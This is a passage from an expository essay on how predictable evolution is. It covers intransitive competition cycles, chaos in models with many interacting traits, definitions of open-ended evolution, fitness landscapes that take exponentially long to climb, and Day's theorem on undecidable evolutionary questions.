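| Contest | Lead (%) | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 335 over ancestor | 3.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Generation 1,000 over generation 335 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 2.0 |
| Ancestor over generation 1,000 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |

The ranking part corresponds to scores of 0 for the ancestor, 1.8 for the generation-335 clone and 1.0 for the generation-1,000 clone. These are the fixed scores that best fit the three results, but they predict the wrong winner in two of them.

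Squaring the numbers in each column and adding them up shows how cyclic the set is. The total for the leads is 16.88, which is exactly the sum of 4.88 for the ranking part and 12 for the cyclic part, so the contest is about 71% cyclic. The result is very different if the ancestor is replaced with its virus-free version, which loses to the last clone by 4.3%. Assuming that the generation-335 clone still leads this version by 3.8%, the sum round the circle falls to 0.7 and the contest is less than 1% cyclic.

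The method also separates strong cycles from weak ones. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time, Strang and colleagues calculate a cyclic part of size 7.96. If each wins only 51% of the time, the size is 0.07, although the list of winners is the same. The method can also find cyclic tendencies when a valid ranking exists. Suppose A beats B and B beats C 99% of the time, but A beats C only 51% of the time. The order A, B, C puts the likelier winner first in every pair, but the cyclic part is still about 5.3 because C does far better against A than we would expect from its results against B.

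Poor data can create the appearance of cycles. Strang and colleagues show that if the results of every pairing among *m* competitors are independent random draws, the ranking part accounts on average for only 2 ÷ *m* of the total, or 10% for 20 competitors. Researchers who fill in missing contests with random results will therefore tend to overestimate how cyclic a community is. More recent work, such as *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026), builds the same split into statistical models of paired comparisons.

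### How common cycles are

If a coin toss decided each pairwise contest among three species, two of the eight equally likely sets of results would be cycles. Chance alone would therefore make 25% of triplets cyclic, but several studies have found a lower percentage.

For *Intransitivity is infrequent and fails to promote annual plant coexistence* (2017), Godoy, Stouffer and colleagues sowed 18 annual plant species in a Californian grassland. They grew each species with each competitor at a range of densities and used the results to model competition. Of the 816 possible triplets, 126 (about 15%) were cyclic. A stricter method, which left out pairs able to coexist by themselves, gave 19%.

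Cycles also did little to keep species together in the model. Of 261,972 combinations of three or more species, only four could coexist stably, and only one of those contained a cycle. When the team removed niche differences, which make each species compete more strongly with its own kind than with others, no combination could coexist. Godoy and colleagues suggest that the cycles were too uneven. A cycle best helps species coexist when each one beats the next by about the same margin, but in this grassland the superior species' advantage ranged from a factor of 1.03 to about 65,000.

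Among bacteria the ranking can be even clearer. In *Co-occurring soil bacteria exhibit a robust competitive hierarchy* (2017), Higgins, Friedman and colleagues grew 20 strains that live together in soil against each other in pairs. They found a strong hierarchy and no significant sign of cycles, and this held in several environments. When they grew all 20 together, only three survived, all among the strongest in the paired contests.

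*Transitive interactions among rhizobia determine their symbiotic fitness* (2026) reports a similar hierarchy among bacteria that live in partnership with legumes, both in pairs and in mixtures of six or eight strains. It also cites work in which mixing up to 68 strains changed their ranking only slightly. Where such results hold, a forecaster can use paired contests to predict which members of a much larger community will do well.

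*Mechanisms of biodiversity between Campylobacter sequence types* reports a strong hierarchy with some cycles among the *Campylobacter* bacteria in a flock of chickens. Greig and Ono call circular interactions common in nature, citing a survey of five major groups of organisms.

Part of the disagreement comes from method. Godoy and colleagues object that some studies reporting widespread cycles inferred them from species' abundances without considering niche differences as another explanation. Their own experiment covered one year in a fairly uniform field, and they accept that a more varied habitat might contain more cycles. They also question whether coin tosses are the right standard of comparison, so finding fewer cycles than chance would produce does not necessarily mean that cycles are rare.

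In theory, competition should produce a hierarchy if it depends mainly on one trait, such as how efficiently a species consumes a shared food, because species can then be ranked by that trait. In the models from *Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities* (2026), cycles remained much rarer than in random communities, even with other weak forms of competition and with species feeding on each other's waste.

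*The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (Cebra and Strang, 2024) gives a more general reason why cycles can disappear. If a small change in a trait always makes a small change in the result of a contest, then among very similar competitors, each one's lead is roughly proportional to the difference in the trait, as if the trait were a score. As the competitors become more alike, the error in this approximation shrinks faster than the leads. Selection often makes a population more uniform, so it can also remove cycles.

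The argument does not cover traits that switch on or off. One viral mutation that Buskirk and colleagues tested was the deletion of a single letter of the virus's genetic code, and yeast carrying the mutated virus could neither make the toxin nor survive it.

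## Chaos in the evolution of many traits at once

The cycles described so far involve a few fixed types. When many traits evolve together and affect each other's value, a population may instead follow a path that neither settles nor repeats. Its future may then be impossible to forecast for long, even if nothing in the process is random. This behavior is called deterministic chaos. It is deterministic because the present state fixes the future, and chaotic because small differences between starting states grow exponentially while the states stay within bounds.

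Suppose a forecaster measures a population's traits with a small error *e*. In a chaotic system, the error grows to about *e* × exp(*kt*) after time *t*, until it is as large as the range of the traits, *R*. The growth rate *k* is the system's largest Lyapunov exponent. The error reaches *R* after a time of about ln(*R* ÷ *e*) ÷ *k*, called the prediction horizon. After that, the forecast is no better than a guess from long-run frequencies.

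Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately adds only ln(1,000) ÷ *k*, or about 6.9 ÷ *k*, to the horizon. If errors double every 100 generations, for example, *k* is about 0.0069 per generation:

| Initial error, as a share of the range | Prediction horizon |
|---|---|
| One thousandth | 1,000 generations |
| One millionth | 2,000 generations |
| One billionth | 3,000 generations |

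If the error instead grew each generation by a fixed amount proportional to the initial error, a thousandfold reduction in that initial error would make the prediction horizon about a thousand times longer.

### How a population moves through trait space

Biologists often study the long-term evolution of traits with adaptive dynamics, a method that treats evolution as a series of small replacements. The population starts as one resident type with a list of trait values *x*, and then a mutant with slightly different values *y* appears. While the mutant is rare, its growth rate depends only on the residents around it. If that rate is positive, the mutant can spread and become the new resident.

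Ispolatov and Doebeli (2013), in *Chaos and Unpredictability in Evolution*, use a standard model of competition, in which the mutant's growth rate is

1 − *α* × *K*(*x*) ÷ *K*(*y*).

Here *K* is the carrying capacity, the number of individuals the environment can support if they are all of one type. The number *α* measures how strongly a resident competes with a mutant, where 1 is the strength of competition between identical individuals. If the environment can support 1,000 residents or 950 mutants, and *α* is 0.9, the mutant's growth rate is 1 − 0.9 × 1,000 ÷ 950, or about 0.05. The mutant therefore spreads even though the environment can support fewer mutants than residents.

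Comparing mutants that differ slightly in each trait shows the direction in which the growth rate rises fastest. The population moves in that direction, at a speed proportional to the slope. But each move changes the residents, which changes the slope for the next mutant. With *d* traits, the resulting equation for trait *i* is

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = Σ *b*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ + Σ *a*ᵢⱼₖ*x*ⱼ*x*ₖ − *x*ᵢ³.

The first sum contains the separate effects of all the traits on selection for trait *i*, and the second contains the effects of pairs of traits. The last term comes from the carrying capacity, which is highest when every trait is zero. It pulls extreme values back, so the population stays within a bounded region.

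A single trait always settles at a fixed value. If d*x*/d*t* = *x* − *x*³, for example, a population that starts at 0.5 rises to 1 and stays there. Two traits can cycle, but chaos in equations of this kind needs at least three traits. The shares of rock, paper and scissors could not become chaotic because only two of them vary independently.

### More traits, more chaos

Ispolatov and Doebeli drew all the coefficients *a* and *b* at random from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. For almost every number of traits they tried, they used 50 sets of coefficients, each with four random starting points. To measure *k*, they repeatedly nudged a copy of a simulated population and recorded how fast it moved away from the original.

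Chaos became noticeable at about 15 traits and was the most common outcome from about 35. Above 75 traits, essentially every run was chaotic.

One reason is that a population can stay at a resting point only if the point is stable in every direction. Ispolatov and Doebeli estimate an 85% chance of stability in any one direction. If the directions are independent, the chance that a resting point is stable in all of them is about 20% with ten directions and 0.03% with fifty.

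They turn this reasoning into a formula for the share of chaotic runs by assuming that *d* traits have 3*d* resting points. That count seems too low, since two traits that don't interact can each have three resting values, giving nine combinations, not six. The formula fits the simulations reasonably well, but the simulations are the better evidence.

Other work supports the general pattern. *Chaos in high-dimensional dynamical systems* (Ispolatov, Doebeli and colleagues, 2014) tested three families of equations with random coefficients. The probability of chaos was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 with three variables, and rose to nearly 1 with about fifty. *Persistent Chaos in High Dimensions*, an earlier survey of a different class of systems, found that chaos becomes harder to remove as the number of variables grows.

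Ispolatov and Doebeli apply their result to Gould's thought experiment of replaying the tape of life. Whether a mutation occurs at a given time slightly changes the population's position, and chaos can turn that difference into completely different traits much later. They conclude that a replay could have a completely different outcome, even if selection itself involves no chance.

It is hard to say how soon that would happen, because the model's time units do not correspond to years, but we can compare the horizon with the pace of evolution in the model. If time is rescaled to allow for the number of traits, *k* approaches about 0.235 in large systems, so a thousandfold better measurement extends the forecast by about 29 units. Ispolatov and colleagues estimate that the push of selection on a trait changes about every 3.85 units, so it would change seven or eight times during that extension.

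A forecast of only one or two traits may stay accurate for longer. In a run with 150 traits, two populations that started 0.001 apart looked identical in two chosen traits for a long time before they separated. Errors grow in only a small fraction of directions, so the error in any given trait may be small at first.

### Changing environments and splitting lineages

The model assumes a constant environment and a single lineage, and later studies relaxed both assumptions. In *Chaos and the (un)predictability of evolution in a changing environment*, Rego-Costa, Débarre and Chevin (2018) made the best trait values oscillate in a system that would otherwise be chaotic. Strong oscillations made chaos less likely and reduced the remaining swings. Weak oscillations could make chaos more likely, but they also made the traits follow the environment more closely. Rego-Costa and colleagues conclude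 that chaos need not make evolution unpredictable. This helps forecasters most when the environment is predictable, as the seasons are.

Ispolatov, Madhok and Doebeli (2015) showed in *Individual-Based models for adaptive diversification in high-dimensional phenotype spaces* that a lineage can also split in two while its traits are still changing. Splitting might make chaos more likely, since every new lineage adds its own set of evolving traits. In *Diversity and coevolutionary dynamics in high-dimensional phenotype spaces*, Doebeli and Ispolatov (2017) tested this by simulating communities with two, three or four traits per lineage. Lineages with similar traits competed most strongly, so their traits tended to diverge.

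Single lineages stopped evolving in about 85% of cases with two traits and 74% with four. Communities with a few lineages were more likely to keep evolving. But as the number of lineages approached the maximum that could coexist, almost all communities stopped evolving, because each lineage had neighbours on every side and no room to change further. In one three-trait system, 12 lineages kept evolving irregularly. When the limit on splitting was raised, the number of lineages grew to about 30 and the average speed of evolution fell to about one sixtieth of its earlier value.

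So in these models, irregular change fades as diversity grows. But Doebeli and Ispolatov sorted the runs by speed of evolution, not by how fast errors grew, so the runs that kept evolving may include regular cycles as well as chaos. The maximum number of lineages also rose exponentially with the number of traits. Simulating more than four traits was impractical, but if the trend continues, organisms with fifty traits might need an enormous number of lineages before evolution slowed down. Doebeli and Ispolatov expect the slowdown with any number of traits, provided that similarity in each trait increases competition.

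Other models give a different answer. In *Continual Evolution in Nonreciprocal Ecological Models*, Mahadevan and Fisher (2024) add new strains one at a time to communities that can hold many. The community settles after each arrival, but in a wide range of cases the replacement of strains never slows down. In these cases, one strain's effect on another differs from the reverse effect. When this asymmetry is weak, replacement keeps slowing down in one type of model, and a handful of strains make up much of the community.

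Even where strains replace one another forever, some statistics can be predicted without knowing which strains will be present. In the simplest case, Mahadevan and Fisher calculate that the number of strains settles at about 58% of the largest number that could coexist stably. The average strain lasts for as many successful invasions as there are strains in the community, so in a community of 50 it survives about 50 invasions.

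### Weather and climate

Ispolatov and Doebeli compare evolution to the weather, which is also chaotic. Meteorologists can't say whether it will rain on a given day next year, but they can predict features of the climate, such as how many wet days to expect. A bounded chaotic system can also have a climate, which is the share of time it spends in each of its possible states.

In the simulations with 100 and 150 traits, the values of each trait over a long run formed the same distribution, apart from a change of scale, regardless of which coefficients had been drawn. The distribution had a peak at zero, where the carrying capacity is highest, and one on either side. One could therefore predict how often a trait would lie in a given range without knowing the population's present state.

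Long-run frequencies can predict single traits or averages, but they are of little use for predicting whether an organism with a particular combination of traits will appear within any realistic period. Ispolatov and Doebeli describe the chaotic paths as filling the available trait space, but with 100 traits, even dividing each into "high" and "low" gives 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. A population that reached a new combination every hour for four billion years would go through fewer than 10^14 of them.

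A real population's climate may also be harder to learn. The model's distribution is so regular because each trait responds to the sum of thousands of random influences. If real influences are less varied, a forecaster may have to estimate the frequencies from a record that is much longer than the prediction horizon and covers a period when the environment changed little.

### Whether random coefficients represent real organisms

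Ispolatov and Doebeli defend choosing their coefficients at random by arguing that any competition model that keeps traits within bounds has approximately the same form as theirs. Realistic models are therefore a subset of the models they sampled, so if nearly all the sampled models are chaotic, a realistic one probably is too. They also found that the results did not depend on the exact distribution of the coefficients or on the total strength of the interactions.

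The argument works only if realistic models resemble a random sample. In the simulations, every pair of traits affects selection on every trait, so a model with 50 traits has 125,000 pairwise coefficients. If the traits formed ten separate groups of five, each group would evolve like an organism with five traits, for which chaos is rare. If no traits interacted, the population would always settle at an equilibrium. The approximation is also most accurate near one point in trait space, but the chaotic paths range widely.

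Mahadevan and Fisher make a more modest case for randomness, as a stand-in for unknown complexity that can reveal general patterns. Researchers would have to measure how many traits affect competition in real organisms and how strongly those traits interact. Ispolatov and Doebeli point to the complexity of bacterial metabolism and to newly separated fish species that differ across the whole genome, but they acknowledge that there is little direct data.

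### Evidence from living populations

Field studies show that the feedback responsible for chaos in these models can also make evolution more predictable. *Natural selection and the predictability of evolution in Timema stick insects* used 25 years of data on camouflage in one species. Changes in the frequency of its colour forms were only modestly predictable (r² = 0.14), because they depended on several kinds of selection and on the year's climate. Changes in its pattern forms were highly predictable, because their frequencies consistently went up and down. *Evolution repeats itself in replicate long-term studies in the wild* found similar changes in the frequency of stripes in all the populations it covered, and a field experiment indicated that selection pushed the frequency back towards a balance point.

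The strength of such feedback determines whether it helps or hinders prediction. *Frequency dependence and the predictability of evolution in a changing environment* measures this strength by a slope *D*, the change in a type's frequency over one generation per unit of difference from the balance point. The difference is therefore multiplied by 1 + *D* each generation. If *D* is −0.5, the difference halves. If *D* is −1.5, the frequency overshoots the balance point and ends up half as far away on the other side. If *D* is −2.5, it ends up one and a half times as far away on the other side, and the swings grow. Slopes steeper than −2 can cause lasting cycles or even chaos. One variable is enough for chaos here because change happens in jumps from one generation to the next.

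None of these field studies tests the prediction about dozens of interacting traits. Testing it would require tracking many traits over very long periods. According to *Does evolution select against chaos?*, clear evidence of chaos is sparse even for population size, which is much easier to track, and comes mostly from laboratory populations. One proposed explanation is that evolution favours stable populations.

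For now, a failed forecast is not good evidence of chaos. Nosil, Flaxman and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing our ability to predict contemporary evolution*, argue that poor data often limit prediction and that feasible fieldwork could improve forecasts. We could distinguish chaos from poor data by testing how much longer forecasts stay accurate as measurements improve, since under chaos each further extension would take more measurement effort than the last.

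### Chaos without endless novelty

Chaos can make the outcome unpredictable without premise two, the endless supply of new variants. In Ispolatov and Doebeli's model, the number of traits is fixed and their values stay within bounds. A chaotic population never returns to exactly the same state, but it can come arbitrarily close to an earlier one. A forecaster who uses Lewontin's tolerance limits to treat nearly identical states as the same therefore has a finite, though possibly extremely long, list of states to consider.

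Adding a new kind of trait is a different process, because it adds a dimension to the trait space. In the simulations in *Competition-driven evolution of organismal complexity*, lineages differed in only one trait until four of them had filled its available range. A newly split lineage then began to evolve in a second trait. Doebeli and Ispolatov suggest that such additions could restart rapid evolution in a community that had settled down, and give the origin of flight in birds as a possible example.

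## Why adaptation may have no end point

New traits such as flight suggest that evolution might keep producing new forms forever. Whether it does depends partly on what counts as new, and researchers define open-ended evolution in several ways.

### Three definitions

Day gives every possible state of a population its own whole number, so evolution becomes a sequence of numbers. Evolution is open-ended if no number ever occurs twice. If chance plays a part, at least one state that was impossible before must become possible in every generation. This definition does not involve fitness, so a population whose members gained one useless letter of DNA each generation would qualify even if it never adapted.

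Tim Taylor, in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, requires the novelties to be adaptive. He distinguishes three kinds by how much they would force an observer to revise a description of the system:

- *Exploratory* novelty fits the existing description. An example is a new species with a different number of vertebrae.
- *Expansive* novelty changes the description but needs no new concepts, as when a new species of a known genus occupies a new niche.
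- *Transformational* novelty needs a new concept, as winged flight and vision did.

Evolution is open-ended in one of these senses if it never stops producing the corresponding kind of adaptive novelty. How a novelty is classified depends on the description chosen at the start. Flight, for example, is transformational only if the original description had no concept of it.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a definition that covers both artificial systems and biological evolution. An observer sees the first *t* things a system produces and predicts a later one, number *T*. Let *L*(*t*, *T*) be the expected error. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

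- *Novelty*: for every *t* and *T*, there is a still later product *T*′ with *L*(*t*, *T*′) > *L*(*t*, *T*).
- *Learnability*: seeing more of the history always reduces the error in predicting any given later product.

A television showing random static fails the novelty condition. Once a viewer has learned that every picture is equally likely, no later picture is harder to predict than the others. A television that keeps switching to unrelated kinds of static fails the learnability condition, because seeing the earlier kinds doesn't help the viewer predict the next one.

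The answer also depends on the observer. AlphaZero, a program that learns the board game Go by playing against itself, can keep surprising human experts as it improves. But Hughes and colleagues point out that an oracle who knew the perfect strategy and judged each version by its results against that strategy would not find any version novel.

Open-ended evolution is unpredictable partly because this definition requires an observer with a fixed amount of experience to make ever larger errors. Premise two would then already contain much of the conclusion. The counter that runs 1, 2, 3 and so on is open-ended in Day's sense but not under this definition, since an observer who knows the rule makes no errors.

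To ask whether endless evolution can be predicted, we need a definition of it that does not mention prediction. Day's definition is suitable, and Taylor's requirement that the novelties be adaptive excludes cases like the useless DNA.

### A hill that takes too long to climb

Biologists often picture evolution in a constant environment as a climb on a fitness landscape. Each genotype's height is its fitness, and neighbouring genotypes differ by a single mutation. A peak is a genotype that no single mutation can improve. In a finite landscape, a population that only moves uphill can never return to an earlier genotype, so it must eventually stop at a peak. Biologists have often assumed that populations reach a peak fairly soon.

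The computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev challenged that assumption in the journal *Genetics* in 2019. He argued that the ways mutations combine can turn the mountain into a maze, according to the University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution*. His earlier paper, *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013), gives the mathematics.

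If every mutation is either always helpful or always harmful, adaptation across *n* sites that can each take two forms takes at most *n* steps. A longer path requires sign epistasis, where a mutation raises fitness in combination with some genes and lowers it in combination with others.

Cohen, Jeavons and colleagues (2026), in *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents*, give an example with only five sites. Call them *c* and 1 to 4, and let each be 0 (unmutated) or 1 (mutated). The fitness of a genotype is

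11*c* + *x*₁ + *x*₂ + 3*x*₃ + *x*₄ + 2*x*₁*x*₂ − 2*x*₃*x*₄ − *c*(2*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ + 4*x*₃ + 2*x*₄).

A population that starts with no mutations can take this route, on which every step raises fitness by 1:

| Step | Change | *c* | Sites 1–4 | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | 0 | 0000 | 0 |
| 1 | site 2 mutates | 0 | 0100 | 1 |
| 2 | site 4 mutates | 0 | 0101 | 2 |
| 3 | site 3 mutates | 0 | 0111 | 3 |
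| 4 | *c* mutates | 1 | 0111 | 4 |
| 5 | site 1 mutates | 1 | 1111 | 5 |
| 6 | *c* reverts | 0 | 1111 | 6 |
| 7 | site 4 reverts | 0 | 1110 | 7 |
| 8 | *c* mutates again | 1 | 1110 | 8 |
| 9 | site 3 reverts | 1 | 1100 | 9 |
| 10 | site 2 reverts | 1 | 1000 | 10 |
| 11 | site 1 reverts | 1 | 0000 | 11 |

The climb takes 11 steps, although the peak differs from the starting point at only one site. Cohen and colleagues join *n* such groups of four sites through the shared site *c*, with larger effects in each successive group. The longest climb then has at least 10 × 2^*n* − 9 steps. With 81 sites, that is more than 10 million steps.

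However, these landscapes also have short routes. Cohen and colleagues prove that with 81 sites, from any starting point, some uphill route reaches a peak in at most 242 steps. In the five-site example, mutating *c* first reaches the peak in one step. Evolution would probably take this route because, as Haldane showed, a mutation's chance of escaping early extinction is roughly proportional to its advantage, if the advantage is small. The five mutations available at the start raise fitness by 11, 1, 1, 3 and 1 units. If all arise equally often, the mutation at *c* is the next to take over about 11 times in 17.

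In the NK model, each of *n* sites affects fitness in a way that depends on its own form and the forms of *K* other sites. If *K* is 0, the climb is short. If *K* is 1, a computer can efficiently find even the highest peak. But Kaznatcheev proves that if *K* is 2, some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path to a peak takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with *n*.

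In *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026) construct such a landscape from blocks of eight sites. If each block doubled the length of the climb, a genome of 800 sites (100 blocks) would need about 2^100, or 10^30, steps, each a complete takeover of the population by a new mutant.

This theorem covers only populations that move uphill one mutation at a time. Real populations can also recombine genes through sex or drift downhill by chance. Kaznatcheev's second theorem covers any evolutionary process that a computer could simulate efficiently, but it depends on the unproved conjecture that no efficient method can find a local peak in every problem of this type. If the conjecture is true, as most computer scientists believe, no evolutionary process can reach a peak in feasible time on every landscape with *K* = 2.

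The climb can also be long when a landscape has only one peak. Kaznatcheev describes single-peaked landscapes where every genotype has an uphill path to the peak of at most *n* steps. On these landscapes, a population that follows beneficial mutations at random will still very probably take a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of *n*.

These results do not depend on premise one. In them, every genotype has a fixed fitness value, so the ranking is complete, yet the population may never reach even the nearest fitness peak. *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) acknowledges that a single number is an idealisation of biological fitness.

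The more serious doubt is whether natural landscapes are hard. Kaznatcheev's theorems concern the worst case, so they prove that hard landscapes exist but not that such landscapes are common. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that a climb can take at most *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2 steps if the network of gene interactions is a tree, meaning that it has no loops. When Kaznatcheev wrote in 2013, biologists had completely measured landscapes of at most six sites, which is far too few to show whether natural landscapes are hard.

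Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) offer some support in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*. They show that on many landscapes, the time a population takes to find sequences with a new function grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Kaznatcheev also points to Lenski's bacteria, whose fitness was still rising after 50,000 generations, though he acknowledges that the bacteria may instead be moving from one easily reached peak to the next.

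### Rivals that move the peak

A population stuck on a peak can sometimes escape if its way of mutating or developing evolves, because this brings new forms within reach. Taylor argues that the population would still stop at the best available form if the standard of fitness stayed fixed. Adaptation can continue only if the standard keeps changing. Organisms can change it by altering their surroundings (niche construction) or by competing directly with others that are also evolving.

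Evolution can approach a limit even when the best trait keeps changing. Suppose that the best height for a plant is 10 centimetres plus nine tenths of its neighbours' height. Plants that start at ground level will evolve to 10 centimetres, then 19, then 27.1, with each increase smaller than the last, and will never pass 100 centimetres. If the best height were always 10 centimetres above the neighbours, the plants would evolve to be taller without limit, at least until trunks took too much energy to build. Both outcomes are easy to predict, even though the best height keeps changing.

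*Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution in Immigration Games* (Turney, 2020) describes a software contest of this kind. Red and blue patterns of cells grow on a grid, and the colour that adds more cells wins. A population of 100 patterns evolves through 5,000 births, and patterns that win more often have more offspring.

Average fitness within the population is always 50%, because every win for one pattern is a loss for another. To see whether the patterns were improving, Turney tested them against randomly generated opponents. He called evolution open-ended if their success against these opponents rose steadily throughout the run.

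Turney tried 39 sets of rules for how cells live and die. Evolution was open-ended under exactly the rule sets that sometimes let a random pattern grow. Checking for growth takes a couple of minutes, while an evolutionary run can take two weeks. So one could predict whether improvement would continue without knowing which patterns would evolve.

The evidence covers only 50 generations, and Turney warns that improvement might stop in longer runs. He also counted three sets of rules as open-ended because their evolved patterns seemed to compete vigorously, although those patterns won only 50.2% to 52% of their games against random opponents. His measure cannot detect endless improvement, since no pattern can win more than 100% of its games.

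### Innovations that lead to more innovations

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for the forms one step away from those that already exist. Each innovation brings further forms within reach, so the number of possible next steps may grow as evolution proceeds.

Each innovation can create more untried combinations than it uses up. Ten parts can form 45 different pairs. Suppose evolution makes one of them, leaving 44 untried, and the new pair then serves as an eleventh part. It can combine with each of the original ten, so there are now 54 untried pairs. After the next innovation there are 64. Most of these pairs might be useless, though, so adaptation could still stop while untried pairs remained.

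Taylor calls forms that make many others possible "door-opening". One of his examples, borrowed from Richard Dawkins, is the segmented body. The first segmented animal may have been unremarkable, but segments later made new kinds of movement possible. Exaptation, in which a structure that evolved for one use turns out to suit another, can also lead to new forms. It can happen because physical parts have mechanical, chemical and electrical properties. The parts in most evolving software have few properties, so they offer little scope for exaptation.

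The laws of physics and chemistry allowed all these forms from the beginning. As Taylor notes, an expansive or transformational novelty reveals a gap in the observer's model, and the true space of possibilities has not grown. The part of that space that evolution can reach does grow.

Innovations may also change how quickly evolution finds new forms. In some hard search problems, the time needed to find a solution rises with the size of the problem, then falls once a different type of solution takes over. *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* suggests that the origin of eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, was such a shift. If so, the past rate of innovation may not reliably predict the rate after the next shift.

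### Whether finite resources set an end

An obvious objection is that matter, energy and genome length are all finite, so evolution cannot keep entering new states forever.

Day accepts this but replies that a theory may usefully ignore such limits. People only ever count finitely many things, but a theory of numbers need not stop at the largest one they will need. He also replies that a finite space can be too large to exhaust. For example, influenza's smallest genome segment has 4^800 (roughly 10^482) possible sequences. If 10^30 organisms each tested a new sequence every second for ten billion years, they would test about 3 × 10^47 of them.

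But a large space of possible sequences does not guarantee that adaptation will last. If each of the 800 letters affected fitness independently, there would be just as many sequences, but each letter could improve at most three times, so any series of beneficial changes would end within 2,400 steps. Answering the objection therefore also requires one of the three mechanisms: a landscape that is hard to climb, rivals that keep changing the landscape, or innovations that keep expanding what is within reach.

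It also helps to specify a time period when asking whether adaptation ends. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets their conditions up to some time limit. Their example is AdA, a program trained on billions of simulated tasks, whose behaviour stopped becoming more novel after about a month. A forecaster can treat adaptation that will continue for a billion years as having no end point.

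### Forecasting without an end point

If adaptation ended soon, a forecaster could search for the best form and predict that it would win. On a hard landscape, the prediction can fail even if the search succeeds. For landscapes like the one built by Kaznatcheev and Volgering, computers can find the highest peak efficiently by methods that do not climb step by step, but a population that climbs uphill could take exponentially long to reach any peak. On harder landscapes, the forecaster's computer could also take exponentially long to find a peak. If rivals or innovations keep changing the landscape, today's best form may not be the best later.

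The direction of change can still be predictable. On a fixed landscape, a population that only moves to fitter genotypes will keep gaining fitness and never return to an earlier genotype. The rate may also be predictable. Kaznatcheev notes that gains in fitness usually shrink as adaptation proceeds, much like the gains in height of the plants that never pass 100 centimetres. If the gains shrink quickly enough, fitness has a predictable upper limit even though adaptation never stops. Day's theorem concerns a different problem, predicting whether one particular form will ever appear.

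A steady trend in fitness does not imply a trend in anything else. Kaznatcheev suggests that climbs too long to finish could explain why biological complexity seems to keep increasing, but the length of a climb alone does not guarantee that complexity increases. In the five-site example, fitness rises at every step, but the number of mutated sites goes from none to five and then back down to one.

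## What a perfect model of open-ended evolution still cannot decide

Forecasts of evolution usually fail because of poor data, chaos or a mistaken model. Day ruled out these problems by assuming that a forecaster knows the exact make-up of a population and the exact rule that turns each generation into the next. He proved that even then there may be no general method for working out whether a given population will ever occur, and he identified the condition under which such a method exists.

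### Evolution as a sequence of whole numbers

The theorem concerns a very simple population with a maximum size. Each individual carries one piece of DNA, which mutation can change or lengthen without limit. Survival and reproduction depend only on the population's current make-up, and Day leaves out chance at first. The state of the population is the number of individuals carrying each DNA sequence.

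To give each state its own whole number, as Day does, one can list populations by their total number of DNA letters. The empty population comes first, then the four populations with a single letter (A, C, G or T), then those with two letters, and so on. Each stage of the list is finite, so every population eventually gets a number. (The recipe in Day's preprint uses prime numbers and mistakenly gives the sequences C and CA the same number, but the theorem needs only some list of this kind.)

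If *E*(*n*) is the number of the state in generation *n*, a known rule *G* gives the next one:

*E*(*n* + 1) = *G*(*E*(*n*)).

The rule is computable, meaning that a program can work out its result in a finite number of steps. A forecaster can therefore always answer a question about a specific generation. To find the population in generation 1,000,000, the forecaster applies the rule repeatedly until reaching that generation.

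Day's question is whether state *x* will ever occur, with no time limit. It is decidable if a single method always finishes and gives the right answer, yes or no, for every *x*.

### A question that no program can always answer

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no general method can solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a program called Checker always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write another program, Contrary, that runs Checker on a copy of Contrary, then runs forever if Checker outputs "stops" and stops if Checker outputs "runs forever". Checker is wrong about Contrary either way, so no program can always give the right answer.

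Day proves that a sequence of population states can raise the same difficulty. A simpler example than his starts by numbering all programs. We run program 1 for one step, then programs 1 and 2 for two steps each, then programs 1 to 3 for three steps each, and so on. Whenever a program stops for the first time, we add its number to a list.

The numbers on the list can represent the successive states of a population. The present state determines the next, because a program can rebuild the list up to the present number and continue until it finds the next one. State 500 occurs if and only if program 500 stops, so a method for deciding which states occur would solve the halting problem.

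This rule does not resemble natural selection. Day's theorem covers any process that moves from one whole number to the next by a computable rule, and the example shows only that some of these processes are undecidable. It is still unknown whether the evolution of influenza, or of any other living population, is one of them.

### The theorem and its proof

According to the theorem, the question is decidable for every state if and only if evolution is progressive. Evolution is progressive in Day's sense if a computable rule could assign every state a different number in advance, so that the number rises in every generation.

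One half of the proof gives a method for deciding whether a progressive process will ever reach a given state. For state 15, we run the model until the number reaches or passes 15. The numbers rise by at least 1 each generation, so this takes at most 15 generations. If the sequence begins 3, 8, 12, 20, state 15 will never occur, because every later number is above 20.

The other half starts from a method that decides every question and uses it to build a rising sequence. The construction applies the method to each state in the original order. If a state will never occur, it gets the next unused odd number. If it will occur, running the model shows when, and the state gets twice the number of that generation. The run is sure to reach that generation because the method has already established that the state occurs.

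Suppose evolution visits states 4, 1, 6 and 3 in its first four generations, and never visits states 2 and 5:

| Original number | Generation in which it occurs | New number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | never | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | never | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 |

Under the new numbers, evolution passes through 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the number rises every time.

For the states that occur, the new number is twice the count of generations. That count always rises, but this does not by itself make every process progressive, because the numbering must be complete in advance and include the states that never occur. Without the method, a forecaster cannot tell whether a state that has not yet appeared should get an odd number or an even one.

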